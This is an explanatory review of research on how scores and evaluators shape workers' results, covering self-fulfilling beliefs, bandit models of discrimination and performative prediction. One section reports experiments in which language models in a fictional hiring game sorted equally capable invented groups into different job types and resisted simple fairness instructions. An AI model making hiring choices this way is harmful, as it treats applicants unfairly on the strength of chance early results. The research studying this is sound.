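In experiments on the Pygmalion effect, the improvement that follows when a leader expects more of someone, psychologists typically tell leaders that certain subordinates have unusual promise. Employers do much the same when they give managers a score for each employee's "potential". *Ancient Pygmalion joins contemporary management* (2000) pooled 17 such studies of adults, with 2,874 participants, and found an average performance gain of 1.13 standard deviations, enough to lift an average performer above about 87% of the comparison group. In the grocery stores, one standard deviation of manager bias went with a change of only about a tenth of a standard deviation in scanning speed.

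The two figures measure different things, but the settings probably account for much of the difference. The pooled effects were larger in the military and where people had initially faced low expectations, and the review calls for more research in ongoing jobs and in for-profit companies. Unlike a store manager with a hundred cashiers, an army instructor with new trainees knows little about them beyond what the instructor has been told, and controls most of their day. The gains may also fade. *Boundary conditions of the Galatea effect* describes a field experiment in business in which raising professionals' expectations of themselves improved their performance only temporarily. A score that the employer updates every month may have a more lasting effect than a single intervention.

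Some products score workers' risk of quitting, and managers can affect whether people quit. *Middle Managers, Personnel Turnover, and Performance* reports a randomized trial in which the head of a large retail chain asked some store managers to "do what they can" to reduce departures. The quit rate fell by a fifth to a quarter for nine months, and the effect returned after a reminder. These managers spent more time on personnel matters and less on customers, and sales did not change. Since the managers' effort changed the quit rate this much, the rate could also change if managers used scores to decide which workers to try harder to keep.

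The closest thing to a test of that comes from a spa chain in China with 157 stores and more than 10,000 workers. Wu and Liu (2021), in *Managerial Attention, Employee Attrition, and Productivity*, had managers hold private conversations with the employees on a weekly list. In one group of stores, the list named workers who had reported negative emotions in frequent surveys and were therefore more likely to leave. An equal number of stores got random names, and the rest had no lists. Over six months, attrition dropped by 13.9% in the stores with random lists and by 7.9% in the stores with targeted lists, though the smaller drop was not statistically significant. Revenue rose by 6.6% with random lists and did not change with targeted ones.

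Wu and Liu explain the difference by arguing that workers see a manager who talks to everyone as caring about the staff, and one who talks only to unhappy workers as protecting the store's numbers. For this to be right, workers must have noticed whom the manager was approaching, since nobody told them how the names were chosen. The gap between 13.9% and 7.9% could also be partly due to chance. Some targeted conversations did help. Workers who had recently had an upsetting experience were less likely to quit if a manager spoke to them soon afterwards.

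The spa chain told its managers exactly what to do with the list and told them to be kind. Its warnings would therefore tend to prevent the problems they described, unlike the one about the 200 commuters. The list also came from mood surveys rather than a predictive model.

No field study seems to have given managers a model's scores for attrition or potential and then measured their effect on workers. Such a study would need a comparison group whose managers could not see the scores, which would also directly test a live system for lock-in. For now, the claim that these scores change workers' results rests on evidence that managers' attention matters and that managers often act on expectations they are given. The size of the combined effect is unknown.

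### Learning one's own score

A score can also change a person's behavior without a manager acting on it, if the person learns their score. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) tested this online with 566 people, in a game about money rather than a job. An investor can keep 10 units or hand them to a borrower. If the investor hands them over, they triple to 30, and the borrower decides how much, if any, to pay back.

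All 566 participants played borrowers. A model used their answers to a questionnaire to predict whether they would pay back more than 10, which would leave the investor better off. The model had been right 63% of the time in a test on earlier data. Before learning their own prediction, borrowers stated how much they would repay under each possible one, so the experiment shows how the same people would respond to a good and a bad score.

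Borrowers who heard nothing about a prediction paid back 12.15 on average. Those who knew the investor had seen the model's prediction would pay back 13.45 if it was favorable. If it was unfavorable and the investor had trusted them anyway, they would pay back 9.13, a quarter less than the first group.

Most of the change came from people the model misclassified. Bauer and Gill used a separate survey question to estimate who was inclined to return favors. Borrowers who were inclined to do so paid back 31% less after an unfavorable prediction, and those who were not paid back 32% more after a favorable one. Predictions that agreed with the survey answer had no detectable effect. The survey question is only a rough guide, since it matched behavior in about 63% of cases in the group without predictions.

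Disclosing the predictions made the model look more accurate. The chance that it ranked a random person who repaid above a random person who didn't rose from 0.567 without disclosure to 0.603 with it, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. This modest improvement came entirely from people behaving more as their scores predicted. Retraining the model on these repayments would treat some of its mistakes as correct.

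Bauer and Gill trace the effect to what borrowers thought the investor expected of them. After an unfavorable prediction, borrowers guessed that the investor expected 5.79 back, compared with 12.56 in the group without predictions. Part of the drop seems to come from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or standard one hears, because borrowers also paid back less (10.45) when they knew the investor had not seen the prediction. The rest looks like borrowers excusing themselves, because an investor who ignores a bad score can seem not to care much about being repaid.

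A prediction of low repayment did not give borrowers an excuse to repay less when it came from human experts. Borrowers whom the investor trusted despite such a prediction would pay back 12.03, almost the same as borrowers with no prediction. They may have seen the investor's trust as a kindness that deserved a return. Bauer and Gill also consider that people may like to prove human doubters wrong. This result is the closest any experiment in this area comes to showing defiance, but repayment only returned to about the level seen without a score.

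Similarly, a person who is hired despite a low score and later learns of it could conclude that the employer doesn't expect much. But a new employee on probation has far more to lose than a stranger who plays a game once for a few dollars, and Bauer and Gill expect weaker effects where people face consequences. Their method may also have exaggerated the contrast, since borrowers considered a good and a bad score side by side. The result is best read as evidence that scores can influence the people they describe, but it gives little indication of how much they do so in a job.

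### Working for an AI evaluator

Workers can react to knowing that an AI will judge their work, even when they have no score. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 photographs, with a $1 bonus for each caption in the top 30%. They told a random half that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the others that a person would. Those who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions (an average of 251 characters, compared with 229) in less time (85 seconds, compared with 94). They pasted in text for 20.1% of captions, compared with 10.4%, a sign that they were using outside tools such as chatbots.

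The difference in quality between the finished captions was small, and its direction depended on the grader. On a scale of 0 to 9, ChatGPT gave an average of 6.05 to the captions written for it and 6.32 to those written for a person. Three graduate students slightly favored the captions written for ChatGPT, by 5.07 to 4.97, largely because they liked longer captions. When Almog and colleagues compared captions of the same length, both kinds of grader preferred those written for a person, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation. However, the choice of evaluator had changed how long the captions were, so this comparison leaves out part of the effect.

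Motivation also affects how people respond to AI evaluation. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) asked 1,491 American volunteers to write a fundraising message for a charity that fights hunger. Among volunteers who cared less about the cause, those who expected an AI evaluator spent 12% to 14% less time writing than those who expected people. Committed volunteers wrote for just as long in either case. A bonus for good messages made people work longer but did not remove the gap, and neither did telling volunteers that the AI had instructions to look for sympathetic and relatable messages. Message quality differed little. In the unpaid group, readers rated messages written for an AI evaluator about two points lower out of 100, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

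The volunteers who wrote less seem to have doubted that an AI could recognize a good message. In Coate and Loury's model, such doubt is a sensible reason to try less. If members of the distrusted group in the worked example believed that the test passed 20% of qualified workers instead of 40%, only half as many would train, even if the test had not changed.

Discouragement may also build up after a bad result. A week later, Abel and colleagues told the volunteers whether their message had ranked above or below the median and asked them to write a campaign slogan. Those who got bad news from an AI put less effort into the slogan than those who got it from people, although the difference was significant only in the unpaid group. There was no difference after good news. Workers' reactions in both experiments reflected their opinions of AI in 2024 and 2025, and these effects could shrink if people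 come to trust its judgment.

### Applicants who adapt to the evaluator

Applicants have a stronger reason than employees to guess what an evaluator wants. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, report twelve studies with 13,342 participants and consistently found that candidates present themselves as more analytical when they expect an AI to assess them. In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college. Those expecting an AI rated their approach to a task at 6.00 out of 7 for analysis and 4.20 for intuition, compared with 5.59 and 4.82 for those expecting a person. This appears to happen because many people believe that AI values logic over feeling. In a later study, people who expected an AI also described themselves as more analytical than people who were not being assessed, so at least some of them were adjusting their answers rather than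 describing their usual habits.

Real applicants may do this as well, though the evidence is weaker. Goergen and colleagues advertised a real event-planning job on the freelancing site Upwork in two versions, and the 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (intuitive) to 7 (analytical). The average was 4.41 when the advertisement mentioned an AI assessor and 4.02 when it mentioned a person, but the researchers could not guarantee that applicants were randomly assigned to the two versions. In a survey of 1,421 people who had taken a recruitment company's game-based tests, those who suspected that an algorithm was assessing them reported adjusting their behavior slightly more (a correlation of 0.12).

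*From Opacity to Transparency*, which covers eight studies of interviewees, links evaluation by an algorithm to more stress and more dishonest impression management. Making the process more transparent brought both closer to the levels found with a human evaluator. Evaluators who could see AI scores anchored on them and discounted their own judgment, even though the scores did not distinguish honest from deceptive behavior. If an employer used these evaluators' ratings as training labels, the next model would learn partly from the previous model's scores.

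When applicants change their answers because an AI is assessing them, they change the model's features rather than its labels. A model fitted to answers people gave human recruiters would now receive answers written for an AI, and the same words would no longer mean the same thing. If the model favored analytical answers, applicants who had guessed this would get most of the jobs, and the company would collect few records of how people who called themselves intuitive performed on the job.

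## Beliefs that survive because rejected candidates are never observed

A company with few records of people who call themselves intuitive could be wrong about them for years without finding out. The mistaken belief can persist even if it doesn't make them train less or work worse, because the employer has stopped observing how they perform.

### Two meanings of "self-confirming"

In the game theory paper *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993), Drew Fudenberg and David Levine describe players who each do what is best given their beliefs about how the others will behave, and who see nothing that contradicts those beliefs. The beliefs must be correct about situations that arise in play, but they can be wrong about situations that the players' own choices prevent. An employer that turns away every applicant from group B because it expects them to fail fits this definition, even if they would all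 have succeeded.

Coate and Loury use "self-confirming" differently, for an employers' belief about a group that matches the share of the group that trains in response to it. Such a belief is accurate by definition. It also meets Fudenberg and Levine's condition, because a correct belief fits whatever the employer sees, but the reverse does not hold. An economist who calls a stereotype self-confirming may therefore mean that it is true, or only that nobody has seen evidence against it. Coate and Loury's beliefs are self-fulfilling, while untested beliefs can meet only Fudenberg and Levine's condition.

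Employers in Coate and Loury's model would notice if their belief about a group were false, because they know how reliable the test is and see everyone's results. Suppose 64% of group B had trained but employers thought only 32% had. With the test from the worked example, they would expect 128 passes among 1,000 workers and would see 256. A false belief is more likely to last when an employer doesn't know what a test result or résumé implies about a group and can find out only by hiring. Onuchic points out that the traditional theories assume employers' beliefs are correct, and that economists have only recently begun to study mistaken ones.

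### Five hires

Suppose a firm hires from two groups, and 70% of the people in each succeed in the job. The firm doesn't know this. It hires five people from each group and then stops hiring from any group whose success rate is below 60%, which means any group with two or fewer successes. The chance of that is

0.3⁵ + 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ + 10 × 0.7² × 0.3³ = 0.163

or 16.3% for each group. If it happens to group B, the firm's records will show a success rate of 40% or less, and the firm will hire nobody else from B who could change the figure. Out of 1,000 such firms, about 273 would end up hiring from only one of the two groups and 27 from neither.

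The risk is greater if the firm reapplies its rule after every later hire. A group that began with three successes out of five is then one failure away from rejection. The firm has about a 51% chance of eventually dropping each group, although both are worth hiring from.

Overestimates correct themselves. If the first five people from group A all succeed, the firm keeps hiring from A and the observed success rate drifts down toward the true 70%. Underestimates persist because the firm stops hiring from groups whose early hires did badly by chance. Across many firms using this rule, groups will therefore be underrated more often than overrated.

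The firm also cannot detect the mistake from its results, because the people it hires from A succeed 70% of the time, as people from B would have. It loses something only if it runs short of applicants or could have picked better individuals from a larger pool. To find out, it would have to hire from B again, probably more than once or twice. Its record with B is two successes in five hires, and another fifteen hires would bring that to 12.5 out of 20 on average, just above the 60% cutoff.

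### When firms learn from each other's hires

The firm in this example judged whole groups and learned only from its own experience. Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, asked whether the problem remains when employers judge individuals and share all their records. They treat hiring as a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. Each play earns something and gives information only about that machine, so a gambler who always plays the machine that looks best may never find out that another is better.

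In their model, firms take turns to hire one worker each. Every round brings new candidates with visible characteristics, such as an exam score or a recommendation letter. A worker's skill is a weighted sum of those characteristics plus an error that nobody can predict:

skill = x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂ + … + error

The x's describe the candidate, and the θ's are weights that no firm knows at the start. Firms estimate the weights by regression on the records of all earlier hires and choose the candidate with the highest predicted skill. They run a separate regression for each group because the same letter or score may mean different things in different groups. Komiyama and Noda cite a study in which recommendation letters for female medical faculty differed systematically from those for men. But in the main version of the model, the true weights are the same for both groups, so any lasting difference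 in treatment comes from how firms learn.

Komiyama and Noda measure the damage by "regret", the total skill that firms lose by not hiring the best candidate in each round. When one candidate from each group applies every time, firms eventually learn. Regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires, so a hundred times as many hires produce only about ten times as much regret. Early bad luck may lead firms to underrate the minority group, but eventually a majority candidate will be so weak that the minority candidate looks better even by the mistaken estimate. The firm then hires the minority candidate, and the record of that hire improves the estimate. This happens sooner if candidates vary a lot.

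If firms underestimate minority workers, they may hire a minority candidate only when every majority rival is below average, which rarely happens when there are many rivals. If each rival has an even chance of being below average, a single rival will be below average half the time, but ten rivals will all be below average only once in 1,024 rounds on average. Komiyama and Noda prove that when each round has one minority candidate, a single visible characteristic and more than log₂N majority candidates, where N is the number of hires, firms may never hire a minority worker after an initial sample. They call this "perpetual underestimation", and its probability shrinks so slowly as N grows that regret rises almost in proportion to N.

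They also describe the necessary imbalance as small, which is debatable. It is ten majority candidates for every minority candidate at 1,000 hires, and twenty at a million. Many minorities are that small in a particular trade, but the groups are not close to equal in size. However, the theorem shows only that an imbalance this large is enough to cause the problem, and a milder one might be too.

### Paying firms to find out

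The first policy that Komiyama and Noda analyze is a subsidy for hiring people from groups about which firms know little. The subsidy equals the gap between the best estimate of a candidate's skill and the upper confidence bound, which is the highest skill that is plausible given the data. A firm that wants the most estimated skill plus subsidy will therefore choose the candidate with the highest bound.

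In the five-hire example, two successes give a rate of 40%, but a standard 95% confidence interval extends up to 77%. For a group with 700 successes in 1,000 hires, the interval extends only to 73%. A firm that chose the group with the higher upper bound would go back to the group it had dropped, and the new hires would either confirm the low estimate or correct it. Li, Raymond and Bergman have applied the same idea to real job applications.

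With this subsidy, both regret and the total cost to the government grow roughly in proportion to the square root of N, even if the groups are very different in size. The payments shrink but never stop, because some uncertainty always remains. Komiyama and Noda therefore propose a "hybrid mechanism" that pays the subsidy only while the gap is above a threshold. After that, the variety among candidates is enough to keep producing new information. Regret grows at about the same rate as under the permanent subsidy, but the total cost hardly rises with N.

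Komiyama and Noda also consider the Rooney Rule, which the National Football League introduced to make teams interview minority candidates for head coaching and senior football jobs. Amazon and Facebook later adapted it. In the model, a firm learns more about each finalist at the interview, so a strong minority candidate has a chance to overturn a mistaken prediction. But the rule can also take an interview away from a skilled majority candidate who would have won the job. Komiyama and Noda give the rule a mixed assessment and prefer that it be temporary.

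The case for a subsidy assumes that the firm running a trial gets little of the benefit. Each firm in the model hires once, so it bears the whole risk of trying an unfamiliar candidate while later firms get most of the information. An employer that hires hundreds of people a year for similar jobs would keep much of the benefit and might find a trial worthwhile without a subsidy. If its belief is false, the applicants it has been rejecting are already good enough, so it would also avoid the loss that a lone employer suffers in Coate and Loury's model.

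The model optimistically assumes that firms see a new worker's true skill right away and share it with everyone, whereas real employers usually keep performance records to themselves. Komiyama and Noda note that partial sharing would slow learning and make underestimation worse.

An untested belief can also become true over time. Komiyama and Noda remark that if workers could choose whether to acquire skills, underestimation would discourage minority workers from acquiring them. Suppose that 64% of a group is qualified, as in the worked example, and employers wrongly refuse it the benefit of the doubt. Once workers learn this, the share who train will fall to 32%. A trial in the first year would have exposed the mistake, but a trial after the fall will confirm the belief.

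### Good news and bad news

A worker can miss out on a chance even if the employer believes nothing false. *Early-Career Discrimination* (Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici, 2023) studies how employers learn about new workers. As Onuchic summarizes the results, an early disadvantage corrects itself when employers learn from good news but compounds when they learn from bad news, in which case workers who started out almost equal can expect very different careers.

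In a made-up example, Anna has a 51% chance of being highly able and Ben has a 50% chance, and an employer can give an important task to only one of them each month. In a good-news job, a highly able worker has a 20% chance each month of a breakthrough, such as winning a big client, and a less able worker never has one. The employer starts with Anna. If she has no breakthrough in the first month, the estimated chance that she is highly able drops to 45%, so the employer turns to Ben. The employer keeps alternating between them until one succeeds, so Anna's initial one-percentage-point lead hardly matters.

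In a bad-news job, a less able worker has a 20% chance each month of making a serious mistake, and a highly able worker never makes one. The employer again starts with Anna. A month without a mistake raises the estimated chance that she is highly able to 57%, while Ben's stays at 50%, so she keeps the task. Ben gets a turn only if Anna makes a mistake. There is a 51% chance that she is highly able and he never gets one.

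The employer's estimate for Ben is always correct, because half of the people like him really are highly able. An audit for false beliefs would find nothing, even though the employer never learns whether Ben is one of them. The employer doesn't benefit from this ignorance, and Onuchic reports that the employer in the model would choose to learn from good news if it could. The result suggests that a workforce model whose labels record complaints, accidents or errors may be more likely to entrench small early differences than one whose labels record achievements, though this extrapolates from a model with no algorithm in it.

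### People choosing among equal groups

Laboratory evidence suggests that people form false beliefs about groups in much the same way as the firm that stopped after five hires. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) begins with a simulated decision-maker that chooses among four groups for 40 rounds. Members of every group are helpful 90% of the time. The decision-maker uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandit problems. It keeps a range of plausible success rates for each group, draws one value at random from each range and picks the group with the highest draw.

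All four groups start with an expected success rate of 50%. After one success, the chosen group's expected rate rises to 67%, and after a second to 75%, while the others stay at 50%. The decision-maker becomes more likely to choose the same group again, and so learns little about the rest. Its estimate ends up fairly accurate for its favorite and too low for the others. Bai and colleagues contrast this with the "hot-stove effect", in which people avoid whatever once went badly for them. Here, one good early experience is enough to discourage the search for equally good alternatives.

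They then ran the same game with 2,404 online workers in two experiments. Participants visited a fictional city and picked business partners from four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, earning one cent each time a partner helped. In the first experiment, with 399 people, those who chose freely picked their favorite group 22 times on average and their least favorite 5 times. Afterwards, they estimated that partners from the group they rated highest would help 86 times out of 100, and partners from the group they rated lowest 42 times. Other participants had a computer assign them ten partners from each group, and their estimates ranged only from 93 to 76. Some spread is inevitable even in that condition, because each person's own guesses are ranked from best to worst.

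The second experiment, with 2,005 people, tested whether this depends on people making the choices themselves. Some participants watched a sequence of partners and results that another participant had produced. Others saw the same partners with the results in a different order.

| How participants met the groups | Estimated success out of 100, from best-rated to worst-rated group |
|---|---|
| Chose partners themselves | 84, 72, 62, 52 |
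| Watched someone else's choices and results | 89, 75, 65, 54 |
| Watched the same choices with the results reordered | 91, 79, 70, 59 |
| Met ten partners from each group at random | 90, 84, 77, 68 |

The difference between choosing and random meetings was much smaller than in the first experiment, and the larger sample is probably the better guide. The people who only watched were, if anything, slightly more biased than those who chose. Bai and colleagues had not expected this and speculate that the choosers underestimated their best group. A developer who trains a model on past hires is in a similar position to the people who watched. Someone else's choices made the records one-sided, and a model trained on them can reproduce the resulting bias.

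Participants lost nothing by favoring one group, since every group helped 90% of the time. When the groups' success rates ranged from 10% to 90%, people found the best group and judged the groups more accurately, although their impressions of the groups they rarely met were still wrong. The same people might therefore do well in a test where the groups differ and still invent differences where there are none.

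### Language models in the same game

Bai, Griffiths and Fiske later turned the game into a hiring task. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues (not the Wu and Liu of the spa-chain study) gave that task to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026.

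The mayor of a fictional city asks the model to fill jobs over 40 rounds. Each round has one vacancy and four applicants, one from each of the same four invented groups. The 20 kinds of job fall into four types, according to whether people see them as requiring warmth and competence. Doctors are seen as needing both, lawyers only competence, childcare aides only warmth, and janitors neither. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job. The model isn't told this, but it finds out immediately whether each hire succeeded. Its goal is to make as many successful hires as possible. It isn't retrained during the game, so it learns only from the results in the conversation.

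Wu and colleagues measured how far the model sorted groups into different job types with a stratification index:

index = 2 − average entropy of the groups' jobs

Entropy here measures how evenly a group's jobs are spread across the four types. It is 2 for an even spread, 1 for an equal split between two types and 0 if all the jobs are of one type. The index is therefore 0 when every group gets an even mix and 2 when every group gets only one type. Random hiring gives about 0.25, because 40 hires rarely divide evenly. Human participants in the earlier study scored 0.84. The most advanced models that Wu and colleagues tested averaged 1.39, ranging from 0.89 for one version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to 1.83 for OpenAI's o3.

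The sorting seems to have come mainly from each model's early luck. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* describes a model that, after one hire failed as a doctor, made people from that group janitors instead of doctors. When a model replayed the game, the groups generally ended up in different jobs, about as often as they did with different human players, so the models were not simply repeating a fixed association with the invented names. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was a partial exception. When it answered without reasoning first, it had one of the highest stratification scores (1.79) and its assignments varied least between games, so part of its sorting may have come from a stable preference.

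Newer and larger models sorted more, with Claude Sonnet 4 scoring more than eight times as high on sorting as the older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku. The models that sorted more in the game did better on a widely used test of existing social biases. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise inferences from past results and so settle on a pattern sooner. A weak model may look fair in the game just because it ignores the results. The trend continued in the newest models in the published study, which according to Tech Brew were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

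A résumé-screening system that handles every application in a new conversation cannot form beliefs from its earlier hires, because it never learns how they turned out. The risk of self-confirming beliefs arises when an employer gives the system a memory or a log of past decisions and outcomes. Even then, feedback on real hires takes months and is less clear than a message of success or failure. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) suggests that stereotypes can also emerge from interactions among several language-model agents, not only from their training data.

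Wu and colleagues tried many ways to reduce the sorting.

| Change | Effect on stratification |
|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step before answering | Slightly lower in most models, often not a statistically significant change |
| More randomness in the model's output | No significant change in three of four models; the fourth still scored 0.91 |
| Assigning refugees to cities or conscripts to camps, with no points to earn | Still high, at 1.13 and 1.26 on average |
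| Success rate of 10% instead of 90% | Lower, but below the random level in only two cases |
| Success rates from 6% to 87% depending on the job (GPT-4o only) | 0.82, or 0.60 with step-by-step reasoning |
| Adding each refugee's age and education | Lower by 0.70 on average |
| Adding each refugee's hair color and tattoo shape | Lower by 0.42 on average |
| Telling the model to be fair, or appealing to its values or the city's | Sometimes lower, but by much less than with a reward for diversity |
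| Adding diversity to the model's goal | Below the random level in almost all models; Gemini remained biased |

The effect of the success rate fits the explanation from bandit problems. When 90% of hires succeed, the first choice usually works and nothing pushes the model to try other groups, whereas when 90% fail, it has to keep trying them. These untested beliefs may therefore form most easily in jobs that most applicants could do well.

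Personal information helped because it gave the model another way to explain successes and failures. Hair color and tattoos also reduced the sorting somewhat, even though they are poor predictors of whether a refugee will settle in well. An employer that adds data to a system may therefore replace a false belief about an ethnic group with a false belief about something else.

Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash with groups that really differed. Each group had a 90% success rate in one type of job and rates from 75% to 85% in the others. After 40 rounds, the models correctly named the best group for a type of job 26.3% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and 80 rounds did not help. There are 16 combinations of group and job type, so even a model that explored them evenly would see only two or three hires in each in 40 rounds, far too few to tell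 90% from 75% reliably. The poor result reflects both how little evidence a hiring process can produce about differences of this size and how badly the models used that evidence.

The reward for diversity worked best, and an employer could easily add one to a system's instructions. But it may not correct the model's beliefs about the groups, since a model can spread jobs evenly to earn the reward while still predicting that some groups will fail. If success rates do differ, for example because one group has had less education, Wu and colleagues warn that the reward can reduce the number of successful hires.

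## What repeated retraining settles on

When a model's predictions become less accurate, developers usually retrain it on newer records. If the employer's use of the model has shaped those records, retraining may correct the model's mistakes, preserve them, or make the model alternate between opposite mistakes. The result depends mainly on how strongly and how smoothly people's outcomes respond to the model.

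### Stable points and optimal points

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) founded the theory of the same name. It drops the usual assumption that records come from a fixed source and lets the source depend on the model in use. D(m) stands for the data that appear once an employer uses model m, including people's features and their outcomes. In general, the employer can find out what D(m) looks like only by using m.

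Let ℓ(z; m) be the loss, a number that measures how badly model m does on a record z, such as the squared difference between the score and the outcome. Retraining chooses the next model by minimizing the average loss on the data that the current model produced:

m(t+1) = the m that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; m) over records z from D(m(t))

A stable point is a model that this step returns unchanged:

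m_S = the m that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; m) over records z from D(m_S)

An optimal point is the model with the lowest loss on the data that its own use brings about:

m_O = the m that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; m) over records z from D(m)

The formulas for stable and optimal points differ only in D. A developer checking for stability compares models on the same data, while one looking for an optimal point accounts for the different data each model would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, note that stability is easy to check, because a developer can refit on current data and see whether any model beats the current one. Optimality is harder, because data collected under one model generally don't show how another would have done. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, in which nothing people hear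 challenges what they believe.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their numbers can also describe a workplace. Suppose half of a company's new hires stayed more than two years in their last job. If managers ignored the model's predictions, 60% of these people and 40% of the others would still be with the company after a year. But managers invest more in people with a higher predicted chance of staying, so each percentage point a prediction is above or below 50% raises or lowers the true chance by a fifth of a point. A first model that predicts 60% and 40% leads to actual rates of 62% and 38%. A retrained model that predicts those rates leads to 62.4% and 37.6%. With further retraining, the predictions soon settle at 62.5% and 37.5%, where they match the outcomes.

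The model with the smallest average squared error predicts that 66.7% and 33.3% of the two groups will stay, but 63.3% and 36.7% do. Its predictions are too extreme, but they push the outcomes further from 50%. This makes the outcomes easier to predict, so the average squared error falls slightly, from 0.2344 to 0.2333. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, because the model improves its results by changing what people do instead of describing it better. "Optimal" therefore means best by whatever measure the developer chose. If a company judged its model only by accuracy, the model would do better if more low-scoring employees left.

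### When retraining converges

In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, argued that a published forecast could come true even though people react to it. Their argument, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell it, uses a graph of the outcome that would follow from each possible forecast between 0 and 1. If the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, the curve must somewhere meet the diagonal, where the two are equal, and the forecast at that point will come true.

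This argument doesn't show that retraining will find the self-confirming forecast, or that only one exists. Perdomo and colleagues proved both for models in general, provided that the model's influence on the data is weak enough:

ρ = L × S / C < 1

L is the most that the data can change for a given change in the model. S is the most that the slope of the loss can change for a given change in a record. C describes how sharply the loss rises as a model moves away from the best one. If ρ is below 1, retraining on the data from any two models produces two new models that are at most ρ times as far apart, so each round brings the model closer to a stable point. Only one such point can exist, because retraining would leave two stable points where they were instead of bringing them closer together. This rules out lock-in, in which retraining stays in one state although a better one would also be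 stable.

A unique stable point may be a bad one. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal points lie close together if the model has little influence on the data and the loss function is well behaved. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the only stable point is the worst model once people's response to it is counted. This happens when ρ exceeds one half, so retraining reliably converges to the worst model when ρ is between one half and 1.

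The condition often fails in practice because employers and agencies act on cutoffs. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the assumption of weak and smooth influence "patently false in practice". Their companion paper, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), gives the example of Wisconsin public schools, where students get extra help if their predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. It reports that the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff. A tiny change in the model can move a student across the cutoff and change the outcome considerably, so no finite L describes the response.

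With a cutoff, there may be no stable point. For example, an employer might pay all its welders a retention bonus if their predicted chance of leaving is at least 50%, and they might all stay if they get the bonus and all leave if they don't. A prediction of 100% leads to a bonus, and nobody leaves. Retraining then gives a prediction of 0%, so the employer pays no bonus and everybody leaves. Perdomo and colleagues use an example of this form to show that retraining can alternate forever. If the developer retrains on all past records instead of only the latest, the prediction approaches 50%, which is the average over the years, although in any given year either all the welders leave or none do.

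Farina and Perdomo prove that a developer who chooses at random among several models can always reach stability, however people respond. In a stable mixture, no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produced. Randomizing removes the alternation but doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since a stable mixture can consist of one bad model.

### The employer in Coate and Loury's model is retraining

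Somerstep, Sun and Ritov (2024), in *Learning in Reverse Causal Strategic Environments with Ramifications on Two Sided Markets*, connect this theory to the labor market. They show that an employer in Coate and Loury's model who keeps adjusting its standard to the latest data is retraining in Perdomo and colleagues' sense. The standard plays the part of the model, and the data depend on it because workers decide whether to train after learning what standard they face. If the employer used the standard s(t) in the last round, a share π(s(t)) of the group trained, and the employer's next standard is

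s(t+1) = the s that maximizes x_q × π(s(t)) × [1 − F_q(s)] − x_u × [1 − π(s(t))] × [1 − F_u(s)]

As in Coate and Loury's formulas, x_q is the gain from a good placement, x_u is the loss from a bad one, and F_q(s) and F_u(s) are the probabilities that a qualified and an unqualified worker, respectively, score below s. The employer treats the share π(s(t)) as a fact about the group, although its own standard produced it. The process stops when the new standard equals the old one. The employer's belief about the group is then accurate and the standard is the best response to it, so the stable point is a self-fulfilling belief in Coate and Loury's sense.

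An employer that anticipates how workers respond to its standard replaces π(s(t)) with π(s), so the share of trained workers varies with each standard it considers. The standard that then earns the most is the optimal point. In the running example, an employer that starts out distrusting group B and re-optimizes every year keeps earning 0.128 per worker per year. An employer that anticipates the response predicts that accepting workers with unclear results will earn 0.496, so it accepts them in both groups.

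Somerstep and colleagues assume that the whole labor force responds to one employer's hiring standard. That is reasonable for a dominant employer, or for many employers that use the same hiring software with the same settings. A small employer cannot change how the labor force responds on its own, so re-optimizing on the latest data is the best it can do.

How strongly workers respond depends on the reward. Somerstep and colleagues note that when pay for the better job is low, few workers change their plans because of the standard, so the convergence condition can hold. That condition allows only one stable point. In the smooth version of Coate and Loury's model, the belief that nobody is qualified always sustains itself, so retraining would settle on that belief. The two groups would then end up equal because neither would train.

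### Who gains when the employer anticipates the response

In the running example, anticipating how workers respond benefits the employer and group B without harming group W, because the optimal point is also the better of the two stable points. With a finer test, the optimal standard usually differs from every stable one. A stable standard is already the best one for the current workers, so changing it slightly has almost no direct effect on the employer's payoff, but it does affect how many workers train. The employer therefore gains by moving the standard in whichever direction makes more workers train, which means lowering a standard that hardly anyone can meet and raising one that nearly everyone meets without training.

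Somerstep and colleagues illustrate the second point with an extreme case in which a bad placement costs the employer nothing. The employer's best choice is then always to place everyone, whatever share of them are qualified. Workers therefore have no reason to train, so nobody is qualified and the employer earns nothing. The employer would do better by committing to turn away people with poor results, even though each rejection would look pointless at the time.

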